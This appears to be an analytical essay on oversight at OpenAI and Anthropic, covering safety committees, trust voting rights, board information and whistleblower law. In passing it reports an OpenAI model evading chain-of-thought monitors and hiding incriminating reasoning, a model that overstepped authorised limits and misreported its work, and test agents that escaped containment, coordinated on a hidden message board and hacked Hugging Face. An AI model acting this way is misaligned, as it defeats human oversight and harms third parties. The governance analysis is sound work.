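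Design choices can affect safety long before there is a model to release. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found this less reliable with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI released Astra anyway, but it had also found the model better aligned than Sol, with roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

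A careful committee might well have accepted that exchange. By the time of release, however, it had only poor choices: accept the loss of monitorability, require extra safeguards around the model, or hold the model back while OpenAI tried to repair it. A different choice would probably have cost much less if the committee had faced the question while OpenAI was still designing the model. In the blocking rule, d grows as development proceeds, so a right that begins at release takes effect when blocking is most expensive. The memorandum's reference to development suggests an earlier role for the committee, but doesn't specify which design decisions need its approval.

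OpenAI could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing the contract, as Not For Private Gain has asked. However, a precise definition might exclude a danger that nobody had foreseen. Who decides the doubtful cases matters more than how precise the definition is, because vague wording gives more power to whoever decides them, whether that is the committee or management.

### How the committee has used its power

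The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Besides the two formal requests for delay, which met no pushback, Kolter described many occasions when the committee delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review.

The delays caused by questions may be more revealing. A right of approval should produce such delays, since a model isn't released until the committee has the evidence it wants. They also suggest that the committee does more than sign what it receives. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, describes the committee as something that "technically exists on paper", which is hard to reconcile with this testimony.

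Even so, the testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee's power over management. The models involved are not public, nor are the dates, reasons and lengths of the delays. Postponing a release by two days to finish a report is very different from postponing it by two months and letting a competitor release first. The number of models the committee reviewed is also unknown. Two formal requests would suggest a demanding committee if it had reviewed five models, but a fairly relaxed one if it had reviewed fifty.

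The committee gained its power to delay launches in September 2024, more than a year before the October 2025 restructuring, so both requests may have come before the new contract. If they did, they are not evidence of how that contract works. Kolter also testified that the committee "sort of formally requested" the delays, and a management that grants a request may respond differently to an order it thinks is mistaken. Nobody pushed back, so the testimony contains no example of the committee prevailing over an objection.

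OpenAI's other delays in 2026 do not fill this gap, because public accounts attribute them to others. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the September delay of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to concerns voiced by the company's researchers.

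In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within the limits users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them. Neither Jain's quoted remarks nor the two news reports mention the committee. The committee may have asked for the delay, or management may have expected it to refuse the release. It may equally have had no part in the decision. Counting only the two formal requests could therefore understate the committee's influence, but it would be an exaggeration to treat every postponed model as its success.

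OpenAI's first annual mission report could have supplied some of the missing facts. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain listed what the report should contain, including the scope of the committee's approval right and when and how the committee had required mitigations or delayed a model. As of early December, more than thirteen months after the restructuring, OpenAI still appears not to have published one, which leaves no official account of the committee's work to compare with Kolter's.

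When a report does appear, it may add little, because paragraph 17 does not require it to mention the committee. A scholar of nonprofit accountability points out in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* that a public benefit corporation's own board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms. OpenAI would also have good reason to withhold details of a security flaw it had not yet fixed, but little reason to withhold how many models were delayed or for how long.

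In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain hoped that the attorneys general would require the committee to document its important decisions as it made them, with evidence that it had considered only the mission. If those documents also recorded what management had wanted, the attorneys general could distinguish delays the committee imposed against management's wishes from delays management also wanted.

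## The power to choose directors, and whether it can be taken away

OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release on its own. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has to work through the directors it puts on the board, so its influence depends on how many directors the trustees can choose in practice and whether anyone can take that power from them.

### Who votes on what at Anthropic

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company must make before selling shares to the American public. It lists five classes of common stock. The trust's share, Class T, carries the power to elect and remove the majority of the directors. It has no claim on profits and generally no other vote.

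The co-founders hold Class F shares through a company called Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of general votes, including votes to elect the directors the trust does not choose. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares have no vote and belong mainly to business partners such as Google and Amazon, as thezvi notes. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which they can vote only on limited matters. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many of those shares the employee has pledged to charity.

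The founders vote their share as a block. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the majority decides. Dario and Daniela Amodei would therefore need two of the other five founders to join them. If the founders can't agree, their share is voted in proportion to everyone else's votes, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the filing and found no founders' share in the first. The trust had control until a later draft gave the founders their 50.1%.

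The trust's "majority" is also uncertain, because the trustees can count on only three of the board's seven seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which draws on a CTV News report, describes a board on which the trust fills three seats alone and the other stockholders fill three, in elections that the founders' 50.1% decides. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

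The stock market listing helped put Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts controlled companies such as Meta. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic is using this exemption to give Amodei her place, and attributes the exemption to the trust's power over the board. Legal 500 links it to the founders' share instead. If Reuters is right, the trust's voting power legally allows Amodei to help choose who fills the seat on which the trust's majority depends.

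When the trust's three directors disagree with the founders' three, the seventh director decides. That director is fairly secure, since the trust can't remove them without the committee's consent. But the founders are unlikely to consent to appointing someone they expect to overrule them on safety, so the trust will probably get, at best, a seventh director with an open mind.

### From the trustees to a release

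An Anthropic spokesperson said in late 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had appointed most of the board. TheWrap published the statement in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The 2026 prospectus discloses no such power for the trust either, so dismissing the chief executive remains the board's decision.

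Accounts differ on whether the trustees have a say over releases. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a trust that can block important decisions under rules Anthropic has not disclosed. But the S-1's cover gives the Class T share no general vote beyond choosing directors, and companies do not normally ask stockholders to approve a product release. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter as it stood shortly before the listing and found that it entitled the trust to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Selling access to a model does not transfer it, and a right to notice does not by itself let the trust block an action.

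The Journal may have meant that the trust can block decisions through the directors it chooses, or the unpublished agreement that governs the trust may give the trustees further powers. On the public evidence, the trustees have no direct right to stop a release.

Suppose the trustees conclude that a model due out in two weeks is too dangerous, and the chief executive disagrees. The five trustees vote their single share as a unit, so they must first agree among themselves, which takes three votes if they decide by simple majority. They can then try to persuade the sitting directors, or replace the three they can remove on their own. The vote takes little time, but finding a replacement who is qualified, free of conflicts and willing to defy management at a first board meeting takes much longer.

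A recent vacancy gives some idea of how long filling a seat can take. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston recounts. That majority lasted less than seven weeks, because Jay Kreps, another director in a trust seat, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty on October 7, more than four months later. The trustees would presumably move faster in an emergency, but they would need the nominating committee's consent to fill the seventh seat.

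The trust's directors then need four of the seven votes on a full board, so at least one must come from the seventh director or from a director the founders elected. If the seventh seat is empty, the board can split three to three. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided a tied vote on a release. Even without such a rule, a tied board cannot overrule management, so management's plan goes ahead.

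If four directors agree, they can instruct the chief executive to hold the model back and dismiss him if he refuses. The founders could not use their 50.1% to vote out the trust's directors, but they could keep their own three directors on the board. The new chief executive would also have to run a company where the other founders still held senior posts.

In two weeks, the trustees could persuade a director but probably not replace one. Their best chance of stopping an imminent release is to have chosen directors, months earlier, who would object without being told to. Two of their appointees, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard, which at least puts them in a good position to notice a problem. OpenAI's equivalent committee can halt releases, but The Standard does not report that this one can.

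### Who can change or end the trust

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management can't appoint friendlier trustees when those terms end. The greater danger to the trustees' power is a change in the trust's rules.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because it believed the main accountability mechanisms in corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic regarded the arrangement as an experiment, though, and allowed for changes to it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees and the company could agree on changes, but a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. The announcement did not give the size of that supermajority.

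The thresholds of 75% to 85% that commentators cite come from *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter by Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments. That version also required at least 75% of the directors to approve changes to the charter's provisions on the trust. This meant four directors on a board of five, and would mean six on a board of seven, so in either case two directors loyal to the trust could block a change.

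This protection covered only the charter, and stockholders might be able to change the trust's own agreement separately. By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the trustees. The charter did allow the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, or a separate voting agreement that may limit whom the trust can appoint.

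According to thezvi, the prospectus gave the override power to a different pair, the founders and the employees. The S-1's cover is consistent with this, since it describes an employee share class that exists only to vote on certain limited matters. The employee shares also expire when the founders' share does, according to thezvi, as one would expect if the two classes were meant to act together.

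However, the cover does not identify those limited matters or state the majority needed for an override. It is also unclear from thezvi's summary whether "overrule" means reversing a particular choice of director or ending the trust altogether. The reading is credible about who holds the override, but the scope of that power remains uncertain.

The founders' share would also change who could use the older kind of override, if it still exists. Suppose ending the trust required 75% of all votes, and the Class F share counted in full. The other stockholders have 49.9%, so they could not end the trust without the founders. The founders would need only another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the votes outside Class F. If the threshold were 85%, they would need 34.9 points, or about 70% of those votes.

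These are illustrations, since Anthropic may count votes differently on this question. But they probably understate the founders' position, because the seven also hold a combined total of about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express, which cites the prospectus. Google, Amazon and other holders of Class N shares generally have no vote.

The balance of power should eventually shift towards the trust. The founders' share has no fixed expiry date, but it ends once most of the founders have gone. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. This slows a takeover, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one election. Thezvi thinks the trust will run Anthropic from that point, but that this will probably happen well after the date by which the company expects AI to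 have transformed the world. If so, others will already have made the most dangerous decisions by the time the trust is strongest.

The filing also provides for the possibility that someone who does not share Anthropic's mission acquires the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, including their duty to balance the mission against profit, but the new holder would gain the power to choose directors.

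### Should anyone be able to overrule the trustees?

Fried and Reiter defend an override held by investors. They argue that guardians of a company's social purpose may overreach if nobody can remove them. Such guardians do not bear the financial cost of their decisions and may impose losses far out of proportion to any good they do, as Fried and Reiter think the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's did. Guardians who know that a large majority of investors can remove them have a reason to show restraint. This makes the arrangement workable, because investors can tolerate guardians who intervene selectively. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's for this reason, though they do not think it has resolved the tension between mission and profit.

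The claim about overreach is plausible but relies heavily on the example of one ice cream company. It is also hard to reconcile with Fried and Reiter's doubt that OpenAI's directors will restrain the company, since investors there have no comparable power to end the Foundation's control. Guardians can be passive for many reasons unrelated to removal, such as ignorance or sympathy with management.

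The claim about moderation is more convincing, but an override is also most likely to succeed against the costliest safety decisions, which are the ones management is most likely to resist. If trustees delay a release by a month, most investors lose little, so a supermajority against the trustees is unlikely to form. But nearly every investor has a reason to remove trustees who cancel a model on which most of the company's expected revenue depends. Investors who believed the trustees' warning might keep them, since a catastrophe would hurt investors too. However, they would be judging a technical risk from outside, probably with management telling them it was small.

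Stein-Perlman drew the more pessimistic conclusion in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. If stockholders can change or abolish the trust without its consent, the trustees may keep their power only as long as they do nothing that stockholders seriously dislike. Such a trust would look independent until a dispute, when it could not bind anyone. Outsiders could not rule out this possibility because Anthropic had not published the conditions for an override.

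Which view is right depends largely on the size of the required majority. If half the votes could end the trust, the trustees would be little more than advisers to the majority. If it took 85%, holders of just over 15% could block the move, so a few large investors who cared about safety might be enough to protect the trustees. Stein-Perlman later read the charter and found nothing alarming, which he took as a small positive sign, but the trust agreement still contained crucial information.

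Fried and Reiter's argument is much weaker if the override belongs to founders who also run the company. The danger that trustees will overreach is the same, and founders may well judge it better than distant investors would. But trustees who want to avoid removal will moderate their decisions towards what management will accept. If management and its employees can take away the trustees' power, that power binds management only when the founders are divided or when enough employees refuse to join them.

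The founders and the holders of Class E votes could each turn against the trust. Four of the seven founders would have to support a vote against it. Class E votes follow charitable pledges, so they are concentrated among employees who have promised to give their wealth away and who may care more about the mission than the average shareholder. But these employees also work for the founders and own stock, and at OpenAI in 2023 the great majority of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

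There is still a good argument for preferring the founders to investors. They have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and their block of votes protects Anthropic from a buyer or an impatient investor who would push it towards profit. An investor-held override would let such people remove the trustees. The current arrangement in effect makes Anthropic less exposed to investors and more exposed to its own managers. That is sensible if the main threat to safety is pressure from the stock market, but not if it is misjudgement by the founders, which an outside check on management is supposed to guard against.

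### How OpenAI protects the Foundation's power

The OpenAI Foundation's power over the PBC's board comes from a special class of stock called Class N. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but those shares carry no votes.) The Foundation owns too little of the company to control it otherwise. The special shares would give the Foundation little power if the PBC could rewrite their terms, which is one reason the Foundation's right to approve changes to the PBC's governance guidelines matters. The restructuring agreements also entitle the attorneys general to 21 days' notice of certain changes.

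| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust fills three of seven seats alone and nominates a fourth director; stockholders fill the rest | The Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who can overrule the body that chooses | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | Investors have no comparable override |
| Who must approve changes to the rules | Partly undisclosed | The Foundation, for the listed changes |
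| Role of public officials | No comparable agreement | The attorneys general receive notice and can enforce the agreements |

On paper, the Foundation is much more secure than the trust. It can appoint a majority of directors without asking a committee that managers help to control, and employees and investors cannot vote to end its role. But if the Foundation's own directors agree with management about a change, the approval requirement will not stop it.

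The attorneys general could still object in that case, but all the notice gives them is 21 days to ask questions, negotiate or prepare to go to court. If they do nothing in that time, the change goes ahead, so it is up to busy public officials to start a conflict.

The agreements can also be renegotiated, and a stock market listing could prompt this. Fortune quotes a warning that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general could refuse, but a large share sale would be at stake, and investors and employees waiting to sell might pressure them to agree. At Anthropic, the equivalent change happened without any public official's permission, when the founders' share appeared in a later draft of its prospectus.

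### Commitments that management can rewrite

A company can remove a promise in its own policy more easily than a right in its charter. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history, notes that the original system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's capabilities advance faster than the safeguards. The essay compares this requirement to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One critic of the company recalled employees describing the policy in the same terms more than a dozen times.

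The comparison fails because Anthropic could release itself from its commitments. Ulysses could not untie himself, and had told his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It had a serious argument for doing so, since one company's pause prevents little harm if its competitors carry on. But the policy had been useful as a commitment because it was supposed to hold even when Anthropic found such arguments persuasive.

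The policy called for the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees had a right to be consulted but no veto. They also could not have relied on the board to block the change, because their appointees did not become a majority until Narasimhan joined in April, two months later. Even the directors the trust had already appointed may have supported the change. The trustees' advice does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they opposed the change or agreed with it.

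For a few weeks afterwards, in April and May, the trust's appointees had the votes to restore the commitment, and there is no sign that they tried. This is weak evidence, since they may have accepted Anthropic's reasoning or thought it unwise to use a new majority for a confrontation. thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That description would fit trustees who see their job as choosing capable directors and leaving safety policy to them.

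Anthropic could have made the commitment harder to remove by putting it in the charter. Under the version that Stein-Perlman read, changing the trust's provisions required the support of three-quarters of the directors and a large majority of the stock. A pause rule with the same protection would have survived February unless similar majorities had voted to remove it. But tests and safeguards change every few months, too often for them to be written into a charter. A company could keep the technical thresholds in a policy and put only the rule for weakening them in the charter, for example by requiring the trust's consent.

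The listing has made such a rule more valuable and less likely. Reuters put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, more than 300 times what it was worth when it first promised to pause. At that valuation, a 1% fall in the share price would cost stockholders $15 billion. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus warns them that Anthropic may delay or give up opportunities in pursuit of its public benefit purpose. The warning makes it harder for investors to complain that a pause surprised them, but it leaves the decision to pause with the people who run the company.

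## What boards and committees are told

Even a committee with a secure vote depends on the company it oversees for almost everything it can learn about what it is voting on. Managers employ the people who run the tests, write the incident reports and decide which results deserve a director's attention. Not For Private Gain points out that the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are all part-time directors. They can question managers, but they need to know enough about the work to ask the right questions.

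### Four ways information can fail

Suppose a test shows that a model can evade its developer's monitoring. The safety committee may never hear about the test, or may hear about it only the evening before release. Management may tell the committee that the model passed. Or the committee may receive the full result in good time and not understand how serious it is.

A right of approval protects a committee fairly well if management fails to report a routine test, but much less if management fails to report an accident. The committee can list the tests it expects to see and notice when one is missing. Nobody can list accidents in advance, so the committee can't tell from the file that an incident report is missing.

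Accurate information can be useless if it arrives late. In the earlier illustration of the blocking rule, a committee blocked a release because it expected a loss of 10 from the release, but only 5 from delay and 3 from the conflict. Suppose the committee gets the same facts after management has announced a launch date, when the loss from delay has risen to 8. Blocking would now lead to a total loss of 11, so the committee allows the release.

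A false report is harder to notice than a missing one, because the file looks complete. To catch it, the committee needs a second source, such as the engineer who ran the test or the lawyer whose advice management cites. A committee that can't interpret a result needs expert help rather than more documents, which may only make the important one harder to find.

### Why managers may tell a strict board less

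Directors advise the chief executive and monitor the company, and these two jobs conflict. In the model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007), a chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice but also enables the board to monitor more closely. An independent board monitors more strictly, so the chief executive has more reason to withhold information from it. The paper concludes that a board friendly to management can be the best choice.

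A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let a be the value of the board's advice to the manager, k the manager's loss if the board overrules a plan, and r the amount by which sharing the facts raises the chance of that happening. The manager shares them when

a > rk.

With a = 2 and k = 10, a friendly board with r = 0.1 gets the facts, because a is greater than rk, which is 1. A strict board with r = 0.4 would do more with the facts but doesn't get them, because rk rises to 4.

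This is a weak argument for a friendly safety committee at an AI company. Executives give a friendly board information in exchange for useful advice, but executives at these companies already employ many of the best technical advisers in the field and may not need the board's. If a falls to 0.5, the friendly board gets no information either, and the company has a lenient committee that is also uninformed.

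The manager in this version also risks nothing by hiding the facts. Suppose the board discovers hidden facts with probability q, and the manager loses f if it does. The manager then shares the facts when a + qf > rk. If the strict board would discover a quarter of what management hides, it gets the facts when f is more than 8, and if it would discover half, f need only be more than 4. A source outside management's control is therefore useful even when it has nothing new to report, because it makes concealment riskier. A later model, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), predicts that boards will be less friendly to management when information is easier for them to acquire.

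### What OpenAI's former directors said under oath

In sworn evidence at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Helen Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Toner was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, before the SSC existed. If management decides what is important enough to tell the board, the board will miss whatever management underestimates. That may have happened with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 as a research preview.

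Tasha McCauley, who also voted for the dismissal, testified that Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had found that GPT-4 Turbo did not need review by the deployment safety board. OpenAI and Microsoft shared this board, which reviewed models before release. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley told jurors in her recorded deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

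Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, about a version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode. The lawyer told Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

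OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about it to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. That is a good answer when the issue is whether a chief executive told the truth about legal advice, because directors can settle that by asking the lawyers. But deciding whether a model is safe also takes technical knowledge. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified to a concern that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

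In court, Altman answered questions about his honesty in general terms. Asked on cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Musk's lawyer told him that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own AI company.

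An earlier investigation found that Altman's "conduct did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. That finding does not mean he had kept the directors properly informed. Employees also had no confidential way to share information with the investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The investigators may therefore not have heard from the staff who knew most about what the board had not been told.

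Toner and McCauley had an interest in defending Altman's dismissal, but some of the criticism of him came from inside management. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in video testimony that Altman did not always tell the truth. McCauley testified that the board distrusted Altman partly because of concerns from senior leaders. The old board therefore got some of its information from executives who chose to bypass Altman, though no rule required them to do so.

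### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

Much of the trouble behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began at lower levels of OpenAI. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an unreleased research model, when agents running on them escaped. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June 27 alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the date testing resumed comes from Not For Private Gain.

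| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board; they decide that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that the agents had caused |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
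| July 11 | Agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI informed the public one day after it learned that its models were responsible, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble. KQED reports that Hugging Face had by then detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without knowing that its own agents were behind it, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

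OpenAI says the response was slow partly because warnings seen by staff did not reach people who could act on them. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents implied. On this account, the leaders failed to recognise the signs rather than hiding them. California's lawsuit alleges that the company ignored or missed the signs. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

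The chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model knows the facts and chooses whether to share them. At OpenAI, the facts seem to have been scattered among teams that did not put them together. A stricter duty on executives to inform the committee would not have helped much, because they could only pass on what had reached them. The chair's right to receive whatever safety information the PBC's board receives would have failed for the same reason.

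It is not public what the SSC knew before OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, or whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain models. Three days after the disclosure, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The statement indicates that the committee had a role in the review, but not whether it had a role in any decision that led to the attack.

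The committee may also not have known about the more than 80 losses of control during testing that California's complaint mentions. If it learned of them only after July, it could not have noticed a pattern in time to change how OpenAI ran its tests.

Even a well-informed committee could hardly have stopped this attack at the last minute. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is long enough for an on-call engineer to stop a test, but probably too short for part-time directors to meet, understand the problem and issue an order.

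The committee could have been more useful in May or June by asking which tests ran without monitoring and why. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In its outline of the new process, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a test or approve restarting it, but does not mention the SSC. Leaving emergencies to engineers makes sense, provided that the committee later learns how often they happen.

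### Staff, lawyers and auditors

A committee can learn about such gaps most directly by having its own staff look for them. The restructuring agreements require the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract that sets out this support is not public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations.

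Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain thinks this ignores the nonprofit's duty of oversight. Taylor was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role. But a committee that does no research still needs people who can check other people's research, and Taylor's answer doesn't indicate that it has any.

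Who employs the committee's staff also matters. An engineer on loan from the PBC would know its systems but would expect to return to work under its managers. An outsider would be freer to criticise but slower to find the right records. A small team could include both, if the committee rather than management set the team's pay and promotions.

The same applies to lawyers. It is not publicly known whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel. In the GPT-4 Turbo episode, a lawyer who answered only to the directors could have phoned the legal department and asked what it had actually decided, without knowing anything about AI.

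Companies in other industries often rely on internal auditors to check what management reports. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes that AI companies adopt an arrangement common in finance and aviation. Under this arrangement, researchers and product managers are responsible for the risks of their own work, and risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them. Both groups belong to management. Internal auditors examine both groups' work and report to the board.

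An auditor could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring by comparing the list of all tests with the list of those the monitoring software covered, without having to predict what the agents would do. The earlier illustration of the manager's choice also suggests that managers have less to gain from an incomplete report when they expect an audit.

The evidence that this arrangement works is thin. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the whole system reduces risk, and only limited support for internal audit itself. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Managers' impressions are weak evidence that risk actually fell, and the finding may not apply to AI laboratories, which differ a good deal from factories and banks. Critics also warn that risk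 specialists may not realise they see only what the researchers choose to show them. The committee has the same problem with the information it receives.

In 2022 the large technology companies seemed to have internal auditors, but Schuett found no sign that they or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the full arrangement. OpenAI has since promised the attorneys general that its PBC will have an audit and risk committee of independent directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that this committee existed.

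Outside investigators are another possible source, but their usefulness depends on who decides what they examine. OpenAI gave internal records of the Hugging Face incident to two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. That period includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June, so the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff handled those warnings. If the SSC had commissioned the investigation itself, it could have asked for a longer period.

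### Reports from employees

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does, and the committee can listen to them with almost no effort. But an employee who speaks up may lose a job or shares in the company. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind asked AI companies for a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that they also asked the companies not to retaliate against people who went public after official channels had failed.

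Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline". A hotline informs overseers only if its reports get past management. One former employee's account suggests that going straight to the board could be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that its human resources department had officially warned him for sending directors a memo about security. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays his claim that OpenAI later cited the memo as the reason it dismissed him rather than warning him again. Press reports at the time instead attributed his dismissal to an alleged leak of information.

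California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report safety concerns. It covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but a report that accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing is not shared with that person.

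The quarterly rule is valuable because it gives directors information that management cannot lawfully withhold. It probably would not have alerted them to the Hugging Face problem in time. A catastrophic risk under the act involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The team that noticed an agent's messages in late May may well not have seen them as a sign of such a risk. Even if someone had filed a report at once, directors might not have received it before the attack began about six weeks later, because the law allows up to three months between summaries.

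The act protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. A dispute at OpenAI shows why this list matters. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

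The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and had failed to remove when asked.

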